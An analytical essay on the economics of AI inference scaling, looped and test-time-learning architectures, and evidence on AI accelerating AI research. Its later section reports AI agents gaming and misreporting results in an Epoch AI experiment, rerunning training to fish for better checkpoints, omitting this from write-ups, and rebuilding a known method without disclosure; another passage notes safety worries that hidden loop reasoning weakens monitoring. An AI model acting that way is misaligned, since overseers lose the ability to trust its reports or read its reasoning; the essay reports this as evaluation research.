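|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (proportional) | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2.9 times (AISI's cybersecurity tasks) | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 8 times (Greenblatt's illustration) | 3% | 12% | 48% | 192% |

Three doublings turn a one-hour task into an eight-hour task. In the top row, the model's cost relative to a person's stays the same, while in the bottom row the model ends up costing nearly twice as much as a person. Total spending on the task rises in both rows, by 8 times in the top and 512 times in the bottom, so higher spending alone doesn't show which row applies.

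Greenblatt thinks most of the progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind. He excepts some advances, such as those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came from spending much more on compute relative to what a human would cost. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they do not test it.

AISI's data provide a partial test. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed with the time a skilled person needs. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with human time at that rate, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times the tokens, which supports Greenblatt's proportional stretch.

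But AISI's rounded examples suggest steeper growth. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and an hour-long one at millions, so a task sixty times as long takes about a thousand times the tokens. That would mean an exponent of about 1.7, and the model's cost as a share of human cost would grow by 60% each time task length doubles. The examples are only orders of magnitude, and AISI had not yet published the full analysis. The comparison also covers only tasks that some model had solved, and it uses the cheapest success on each.

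A more pessimistic account has the cost growing exponentially with task length. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines real inference prices with an idea of Ord's, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each stretch of work. This is the same pattern that Laber and colleagues found as their problems grew. If H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length T is 2^(−T/H), so it needs 2^(T/H) attempts on average. If a single attempt costs a fraction c of what a person would cost, the agent remains cheaper up to

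T = H × log₂(1/c).

With c at 3%, the limit is about 5 times H. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the limit to 8.4 times H, while doubling H raises it to 10 times the original H. Stakenborg concludes that price cuts can't meaningfully shift the limit and that reliability matters instead. She is right that reliability has more effect, but a tenfold price cut still extends the limit by two-thirds. The calculation assumes that the agent starts over after each failure and can tell for free when it has succeeded. An agent that tests its work and repairs one part at a time should do better, as the continuous runs in *EdgeBench* did.

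A share above 100% doesn't necessarily stop people from using a model, either. A contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* objects to valuing a task by its length alone, since a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. A company might pay extra for work that it can't find anyone to do, or that a machine finishes overnight. But when a competent person is available at the usual wage, that wage limits what most customers will pay.

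### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord looked at models when they were new and expensive. In its reply to him, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, at a high reasoning setting, needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

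The cost falls for several reasons. Developers train smaller models on the answers of larger ones, and they teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. They also run models more efficiently, and new chips make each operation cheaper. Designs that do some of the reasoning inside the network, without writing it out, might save more. Epoch AI gives the example of complex software that costs $50,000 to build when AI can first do it. At the fastest rate of decline, the price would be $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

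The first version of ARC-AGI shows how large such savings can be. A year after o3's demonstration, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro solved about 90% of the puzzles for under $12 each. Savings may be smaller on other tasks, because the whole field has been working on this puzzle set for years.

Epoch AI has similar doubts about its own estimate. Small models trained on the output of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so real work may not be getting cheaper so quickly. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well someone trains it. Finally, the past rate may not continue.

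Frontier costs can easily rise while prices fall, because a given task gets cheaper every year but the hardest task that any model can do gets harder and may cost more than the previous year's. In the bottom row of the table, the eight-hour task starts at 192% of human cost. If its price falls 5 to 10 times a year, it drops below human cost within three to five months and returns to 3% in about two to two and a half years. Ord allows for this, but describes the wait as a lag between what is possible and what is affordable.

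The lag would grow if models reached longer tasks faster than prices fell. If each doubling of task length takes eight times the compute, the model's cost grows with the cube of the length, and its share of human cost with the square. A price fall of 5 to 10 times a year would then let the affordable length grow by √5 to √10, or 2.2 to 3.2 times a year, which is a doubling every 7 to 10 months. On METR's faster trend, the length models can reach doubles about every four months. At AISI's figure of 2.9 times the compute per doubling, three doublings a year raise the share only about threefold, which falling prices more than offset. Ord's worry therefore depends mostly on how steeply cost rises with task length, as long as prices fall as quickly for the longest tasks as for benchmark questions.

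### The measurement that would decide it

Cost as a share of human cost, at fixed task lengths and over successive models, would settle most of this. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure AI agents, METR (2026) defines something close to it. The score s is fixed in advance, x_H(s) is what a person would have to spend to reach it, and x_A(s) is what the agent would have to spend. METR's measure is

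x_H(s) / x_A(s),

and turning it upside down gives the agent's share of human cost. It still works when agents are better than people at every budget, unlike some of the other measures in the review.

An evaluator could apply this to tasks of one hour, eight hours and forty hours, at the same reliability, and repeat it for each new model. The costs should include failed runs, since customers pay for those too. The results would show how quickly the share falls at each task length after a model first succeeds. If the share at first success rose with task length, Ord would be right that frontier performance is becoming less economical. If it stayed level, the bills would be rising only because the tasks are larger.

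METR's public data already allow a rough version. At public token prices, successful runs near the 50% time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next. The time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and this trend hardly slows if runs count as successes only when they cost less than 1/32 of the human price. This is the best evidence against Ord's worry. However, it is biased towards cheap tasks, because models are more likely to succeed on those. The models also ran with different supporting software.

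More recent data from a research problem are less favourable to the agents. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares agents with people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then ran six agents, starting from the March 2026 record, and looked for the budget at which people would start to achieve more for the same money.

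After more than $10,000 of spending, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found nothing that survived re-testing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements. Agents were better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since, but the curves bend as Greenblatt describes.

Cheaper tokens would not have changed this much, because experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. That share was high partly because the agents had constant access to powerful chips and used them wastefully. METR thinks people would have overtaken the agents at almost the same point even with a much cheaper set-up, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements. For work like this, an evaluator would have to count the cost of experiments as well as tokens. The evaluator would also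 need to test long projects, since the 3% figure comes from tasks that take people minutes or hours.

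## Whether new ways of reasoning and learning replace inference scaling or extend it

A model can use more compute on a task without writing more text or making more attempts. It can run some of its layers several times before each token, adjust its own parameters while it works, or build up a memory that isn't stored as text. Any of these methods might end inference scaling by making long answers pointless, but they might also only move the compute somewhere less visible or give developers one more input to scale. In the experiments published so far, using more compute still helps.

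### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

Two opening layers turn the text so far into an internal representation, e. The model also starts with a state, s₀, which is just random numbers. A block of four layers takes in both and produces a new state, and then does the same again:

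sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

R is the block, and its parameters are the same on every loop. Each loop passes its state to the next, and every loop also receives the same e as input, which keeps the process stable. After the last loop, two closing layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a token based on these probabilities, then starts again from a new random state.

In training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32. With 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers perform the equivalent of 132 layers of computation. A model does not automatically learn to use its loops. In one failed run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

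The table shows how more loops affected scores on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a short description) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing scores 25%). The speeds and HellaSwag scores come from *Looped Transformers*, a review by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026). Geiping's team lists lower HellaSwag scores for 8 and 16 loops, probably because its table mixes two scoring methods.

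| Loops | Layers run per token | Tokens per second | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 726 | 58.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 380 | 64.7% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 201 | 65.2% | 31.4% |

Doubling the number of loops nearly halves Huginn's speed. The last doubling barely raised its score on HellaSwag but still improved its score on MMLU. Looping helped most on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Huginn solved none of them with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the team marked the answer format. It also wrote out its working on these problems, so the loops added to a chain of thought rather than replacing it.

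### What looping saves compared with writing

A written token carries little information between reasoning steps. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token holds at most 16 bits, whereas its internal state holds 5,280 numbers for every token in the text. In principle, a loop can therefore keep several partial ideas where a written step would have to pick one. Looping also uses no context space and can be trained without worked examples of reasoning.

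Looping doesn't obviously save arithmetic. At two operations per parameter, each extra loop through Huginn's 1.5-billion-parameter block takes about 3 × 10⁹ operations. One token at 32 loops takes about 10¹¹ operations, as many as 14 tokens from an ordinary model with 3.5 billion parameters. To use fewer operations than that model, Huginn would have to write fewer than a fourteenth as many tokens.

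Looping can use more or less memory than a long chain of thought. A long chain of thought stores attention data in memory for every token, but *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software also stores a separate set for every loop. Geiping and colleagues avoided this by overwriting old sets, and keeping only four did not lower Huginn's score on a chat benchmark. They could also stop looping once the model's prediction had settled, with little effect on quality. Stopping early saves compute only if the software skips the remaining loops. In the released code for Ouro, another looped model, the stopping rule picks an earlier loop's answer, but the remaining loops still run.

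Le and colleagues cite one direct comparison with written reasoning. On a set of coding prompts, a model that refined a hidden workspace through repeated loops took 24% less time than one trained to reason in text, but it used nearly twice the peak memory and did more arithmetic. The two models' answers may also have differed in length and quality.

A model can always write another token, but extra loops stop helping much sooner. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained small models with averages of 2 to 12 loops and then ran them with up to 24. The prediction error followed

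L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT),

where T is the number of loops at inference, L∞ is the lowest error the model can reach, and Z and z are fitted constants. The error was close to L∞ by the time T reached the average used in training. To go lower, a developer has to train with more loops, which raises the cost of training as well as of every answer.

Prairie and colleagues see the number of loops as a separate way to scale training. For a model of fixed size, they found that the best use of ten times the compute is about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as much text. This doesn't settle whether making the model bigger would be a better use of the compute.

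### Loops against extra layers

Most early results for looped models came from comparisons with ordinary models that had the same number of parameters but used much less compute. When both use the same compute, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so running it four times is worth about 1.9. Their 410-million-parameter model, looped four times, performed like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

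That comparison used prediction error, which may understate the benefits of looping. In another experiment that Le and colleagues describe, a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3% on maths word problems, against 29.3% for an ordinary model with 24 separate layers, even though the looped model predicted text worse. The benefit depended on the arrangement, as four layers run six times scored 4.5 points below the ordinary model. Still, a looped model can evidently reason better than its pretraining loss suggests, so comparisons of loss between different designs need care.

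*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance Seed and elsewhere, is probably the fairest test. It used mixture-of-experts models, which hold many small sub-networks and use only a few for each token. This design let the researchers compare an ordinary model with a looped one, which ran the middle half of its layers twice, while matching compute per token, total parameters and attention memory at once. The looped model needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error, and its benchmark scores improved by more than the error implied. Patel and Han estimate that data and design together improve efficiency 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the saving equals about one to four months of ordinary progress.

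In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger looped model, with 20 billion parameters. With training time matched, it overtook an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model after about 600 billion tokens. By their own rough measure, the looped model did about 42% more arithmetic in the same time, because it needed less memory and used the chips more efficiently.

Both teams settled on two loops because further loops added less than other uses of the same compute. With the number fixed at two, looping makes a model somewhat better for the compute it uses, as many other improvements do, but doesn't let the user apply more compute to a hard problem.

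### What OpenAI did with Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built recurrent depth into GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that only part of the model uses recurrent depth, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

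If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps in a row as GPT-4 before it has to write a token, and any long piece of reasoning still has to pass through text. The number of loops is unknown. The online essay that reproduces the statement includes a guess of three or four, which assumes that a single pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than one through GPT-4.

Kahn cites studies in which looped models match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The experiments with matched budgets show no savings close to that size. Such large savings are more plausible in stored parameters, which loops reuse, than in computation.

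Some evidence suggests that Astra can do an unusual amount of reasoning without writing it out. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The forum post *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested OpenAI's models on chains of simple arithmetic with written reasoning switched off. The chains that Astra completed half the time were about four times as long as those of the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. One possible explanation is that sharing stored attention data between loops lets hidden calculation build up across tokens, even when depth per token is limited. Better training could also explain the result, which comes from one person's test of one narrow skill.

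Safety researchers worry that hidden steps will make models harder to monitor, since investigators relied on written reasoning to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face in July. Kahn reports that many of these researchers worry less about Astra than about other developers copying the method and taking it further.

### Updating a model while it works

A model keeps nothing from its loops once the answer is finished. Niu and colleagues use "test-time learning" for methods that change the model's state during use. These methods may change a few parameters, all of them, a small add-on network, or a memory, and the change may last for one task or much longer. Continual learning requires changes that last and remain useful.

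HRM and TRM, two small recurrent models, show how updating parameters can work on a single task. Developers have tested both on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle set on which OpenAI demonstrated o3. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe the procedure:

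1. The system takes the examples from the puzzle it has to solve and makes many altered copies of them.
2. It gives each altered puzzle its own label, a set of numbers that training can adjust.
3. It trains on these examples, changing the parameters and labels until the model's outputs fit them.
4. It solves the new grid in each altered version and takes a vote.

For their size, HRM and TRM both did well on ARC puzzles, but they need more training to solve a new puzzle. ARC Prize puts the cost at $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. This is still inference scaling, but the models use the compute to adjust parameters instead of generating tokens.

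Lasting changes to a model could cut later spending. Suppose that learning a company's accounting system costs $1.50 and reduces the cost of each later query from 10 cents to 2. The savings would cover the cost of learning after 19 queries. Learning would therefore replace a lot of repeated thinking in repetitive work, but it would save nothing on a problem that comes up once.

Models that learn during use also need something to learn from, which inference-time compute can provide. Niu and colleagues describe methods that generate many answers, treat the most common one or the one a checker rates highest as correct, and train on it. This could raise demand for inference, at least at first. It also worsens the weakness of voting, because training on a wrong majority answer makes the mistake more common. Updates for new work can also damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic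 forgetting. A system that learns one puzzle at a time doesn't have to solve this problem, because it doesn't need to retain what it learned from earlier puzzles.

### The model reported as 11 times cheaper

In August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that BDH-CQ, a new model from the company Pathway, cost as little as one-eleventh as much to run as a leading OpenAI model. The report was based on the paper by Engdahl and colleagues. BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and does not use the standard transformer design. Like HRM and TRM, it reasons in loops, but it learns a new puzzle without changing its parameters.

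The model reads the examples one at a time and updates a memory after each:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Dₜ is the latest example, Sₜ₋₁ is the memory so far, and U is a fixed rule learned in training. In the simplest case, each example just adds something to the memory. An ordinary transformer's stored attention data grows with everything it reads, but this memory doesn't. After the last example, the model works on the new grid in a separate workspace H, consulting the finished memory S on each loop:

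Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

F is also fixed. Only the final state becomes an answer, and the model writes no reasoning.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. Pathway measured about 0.85 seconds of chip time per puzzle and assumed a rental price of $3 an hour, which gives a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduces the difference to 11 times.

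The cheaper model was also less accurate, and the comparison is between Pathway's estimated hardware cost and the price OpenAI charges its customers. BDH-CQ was also trained only on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general model. Outside testers reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, though they also co-authored the paper. ARC-AGI-1 is an old test, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best models come close to human scores on it. The result shows that a specialist model can be extremely cheap, but it is little evidence that a general model built this way would be.

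Given examples of sorting up to four bars by height, BDH-CQ sorted five bars almost perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 outputs right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a rerun of the eight-bar puzzles, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. Some of the errors therefore came from failing to extend the rule to more bars, and the rest from failing to carry it out. BDH-CQ could move a pattern and could sometimes swap two colours, but it never did both together in 72 tries. On another set of puzzles, it got 78% of individual grids right but only 59% of puzzles completely right, so it often applied a rule correctly to one grid but not to another in the same puzzle.

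None of this tests continual learning. The memory holds the examples for one puzzle, and the paper doesn't report whether it retains anything useful over a long series of different tasks. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said that verbal chains of thought are "not the optimal way to do reasoning" and that transformers are ill-suited to learning from experience. The company says the design scales to 600 billion parameters about as well as transformers do, but the paper gives no data for this.

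BDH-CQ also benefits from inference scaling. A version trained with varying amounts of internal reasoning solved 21%, 27% and 29.5% of the puzzles at the low, medium and high settings. Going from low to medium raised the cost by 14% and added 6 percentage points, and going from medium to high raised it by another 12% and added 2.5.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that HRM-Text, a looped language model with a billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train and competes with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning tests. Its training text was partly synthetic, so better data may explain some of this result. Controlled comparisons of looped and ordinary models have given more mixed results.

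### A test for displacement

A new design replaces inference scaling if it performs so well with a fixed amount of inference compute that adding more helps little. Anyone with access to two models can test this by measuring each model's time horizon with a given amount of compute and again with ten times as much. Time horizons suit this test because, unlike benchmark scores, they have no upper limit.

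For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the time horizon doubled with each 2.9-fold increase in tokens, so a tenfold increase would make it about 4.5 times as long. The table uses that rate as its baseline and adds three hypothetical designs.

| Design | Time horizon at $10 a task | Time horizon at $100 a task | Effect on inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 hours | 9 hours | |
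| More efficient model | 4 hours | 18 hours | Pays as well as before |
| Model with a new way to use compute | 3 hours | 30 hours | Pays better |
| Replacement | 40 hours | 42 hours | Hardly pays |

A replacement for inference scaling must perform at a level that the current model can reach only with far more inference compute, if at all. It isn't enough that the new method's performance stays flat as compute increases, because some small open models also stop improving after ten thousand tokens, when they run out of useful steps.

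The budget has to be in money or arithmetic operations, because a token count would miss the computation that a looped model does between tokens. The budget should also include any training done during use, divided among the tasks that benefit from it.

Nobody has published this test for the designs in this section, but the available results suggest that they don't replace inference scaling. *SMELT* resembles the second row of the table, but with a much smaller gain. Huginn and BDH-CQ both improve with more compute per answer, though neither performs nearly as well as the best models. AISI found that newer frontier models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, whereas they would gain less if something were replacing inference scaling.

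Astra is the most interesting model to test next, because the result would also help evaluate the METR researchers' suggestion that longer answers matter less for OpenAI's 2026 models. Outsiders can count Astra's tokens but not its loops, so for now they would have to set the budgets by price.

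## Whether existing AI can speed up the search for a new paradigm

Researchers have tested few of the possible successors to today's models, and hardly any at large scale. AI systems could test many more. There is good evidence that they already speed up improvements to existing methods, but much less evidence that they can invent new ones.

### The steps of the search

Developing a new method takes roughly five steps: proposing an idea, writing the code, running small experiments, judging whether the results justify more work, and testing the idea at scale. Epoch AI divides a laboratory's research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

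Current systems are strongest at writing code and running experiments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol chose the training settings and chips and ran Luna's post-training script.

Agents are less reliable over a whole project. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, asked agents to turn a research idea into working code and write up the results. Its best agent often completed 60–70% of the steps but completed all of them on only 3% of tasks. Failures at individual steps could add up to this result. If each step independently had a 65% chance of success, an eight-step project would succeed about 3% of the time (0.65⁸).

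AI systems also propose ideas and test them in some projects, but AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, notes that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This judgement is hard to test because experts often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced AI safety researchers' choices between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices only about 77% of the time. The benchmark has just 92 pairs, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

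An AI system can prepare and supervise the final test at scale, but the test still takes as many chips as before.

### Why a tenfold speed-up of one step may help much less

Suppose, hypothetically, that it takes 100 days to carry one idea through all five steps: 10 for the proposal, 30 for coding, 20 for small experiments, 15 for judging the results and 25 for the test at scale. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding takes 3 days and the whole process takes 73, so the search is only about 1.4 times as fast.

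Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general result. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if coding took no time at all, the process would still take 70 days. The table applies the same sum to other steps.

| What AI speeds up | Days per idea | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 times | 73 | 1.4 times |
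| Proposing, coding and judging, 10 times | 50.5 | 2.0 times |
| The same, and small experiments 2.3 times | 39 | 2.6 times |
| Everything except the test at scale, without limit | 25 | 4.0 times |

This calculation covers only one idea. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers could develop many ideas at once, but experiments to test them would have to wait for the same chips.

Better judgement could shorten that queue. If one large test in ten succeeds, each success takes 250 days of large tests on average. If AI chose ideas well enough that one in four succeeded, each success would take 100 days of large tests, although no test would run faster. Judging the small experiments takes only 15 of the 100 days in this example, but improving that judgement could matter more than making coding instant.

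### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up real AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

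METR estimates that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

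It is harder to say how much of this acceleration AI caused. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then getting gains from large-scale RL that OpenAI had already gotten.

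Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted material. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not reach the same figure.

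Anthropic's own measurements are more dramatic. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Still, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may be wrong if AI writes longer programs for the same job. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

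*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, explains how such a large speed-up could only double progress.

Part of each year's progress (a) comes from better algorithms and part (c) from more training compute. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to contribute 2a + c for yearly progress to double. That is three times their old contribution if a and c were equal, and 2.5 times if a was twice c. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

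Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to perhaps ten times. She calls the number very uncertain. The staff's twelvefold figure is a weak check on it, since people are poor judges of their own productivity.

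The model is less restrictive than Amdahl's law because extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, but in the model a tenfold increase in labour still only doubles progress. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, may be less than a year away.

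The index doesn't measure progress toward a new paradigm, though. It rises when Anthropic gets more out of pretraining, RL and long answers, and it could keep rising at twice the old pace without anyone getting closer to a model that learns from experience after deployment.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests experimental taste, which it defines as the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Any search for a new paradigm would need this skill. On this benchmark, a researcher who reaches an expert's score using half as much compute on successive experiments has twice the expert's taste.

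The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out and reports the results. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in the models' own coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by the human experts who tried it. There were 24 experts in total, with at least two per task.

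Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The low end of that interval means its efficiency advantage over the baseline could be slight. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with little compute, but the best result they reach with their whole budget is improving no faster than before. Its doubling time is still about 14.6 months. Saving compute is valuable for routine research, but a search for a new paradigm needs better final results. *TasteVal* also gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model would choose a promising one.

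### Asking models to invent a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to devise a new post-training technique and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

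On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and the transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone therefore has to check each result carefully, which uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

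Epoch AI then tested models that had already learned about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding it from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, since the models also had trouble making it work once they had it.

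In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to answer each one to the standard of a leading AI conference. The questions were how to describe and control a language model's personas, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the results.

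The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the open web. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The team fixed one software bug, and the agents did the rest of the engineering without human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

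The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and close to those the human authors had started from. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so dropping ideas this way left them with the weakest ones.

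Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents added caveats rather than changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when the team repeated one of the experiments with different software. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike Epoch AI's agents.

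These tests are small, as one covers a single invention and the other covers two papers. The human graders also knew that AI had written the work. Neither test compares the agents with an ordinary researcher under the same limits. SDPO and the two conference papers are human projects that had already succeeded, while many human projects fail. The results therefore show that these agents can't produce a strong new method on demand, but not that they do worse than a typical researcher's average attempt. Several stronger models have also come out since.

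Newer models still do worst on pretraining research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 AI research tasks from about 60 researchers. An agent starts with a working baseline, and its score is the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that it closes. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% has closed 63 of 89 points, so it scores 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. The scoring may partly explain the low pretraining results. On some tasks a perfect result means zero loss, which no model can reach on ordinary text because the next word is never fully predictable.

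### Many cheap attempts against a few large tests

People who expect AI to find a successor sooner can accept that most of the AI's ideas will be bad, because AI researchers are cheap to copy and a search needs only one success. If one proposal in a thousand would lead to a new paradigm, a thousand independent proposals have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Doubling the speed of the search would cut Scott Alexander's median estimate of the wait for an idea as big as the transformer from nine years to four and a half.

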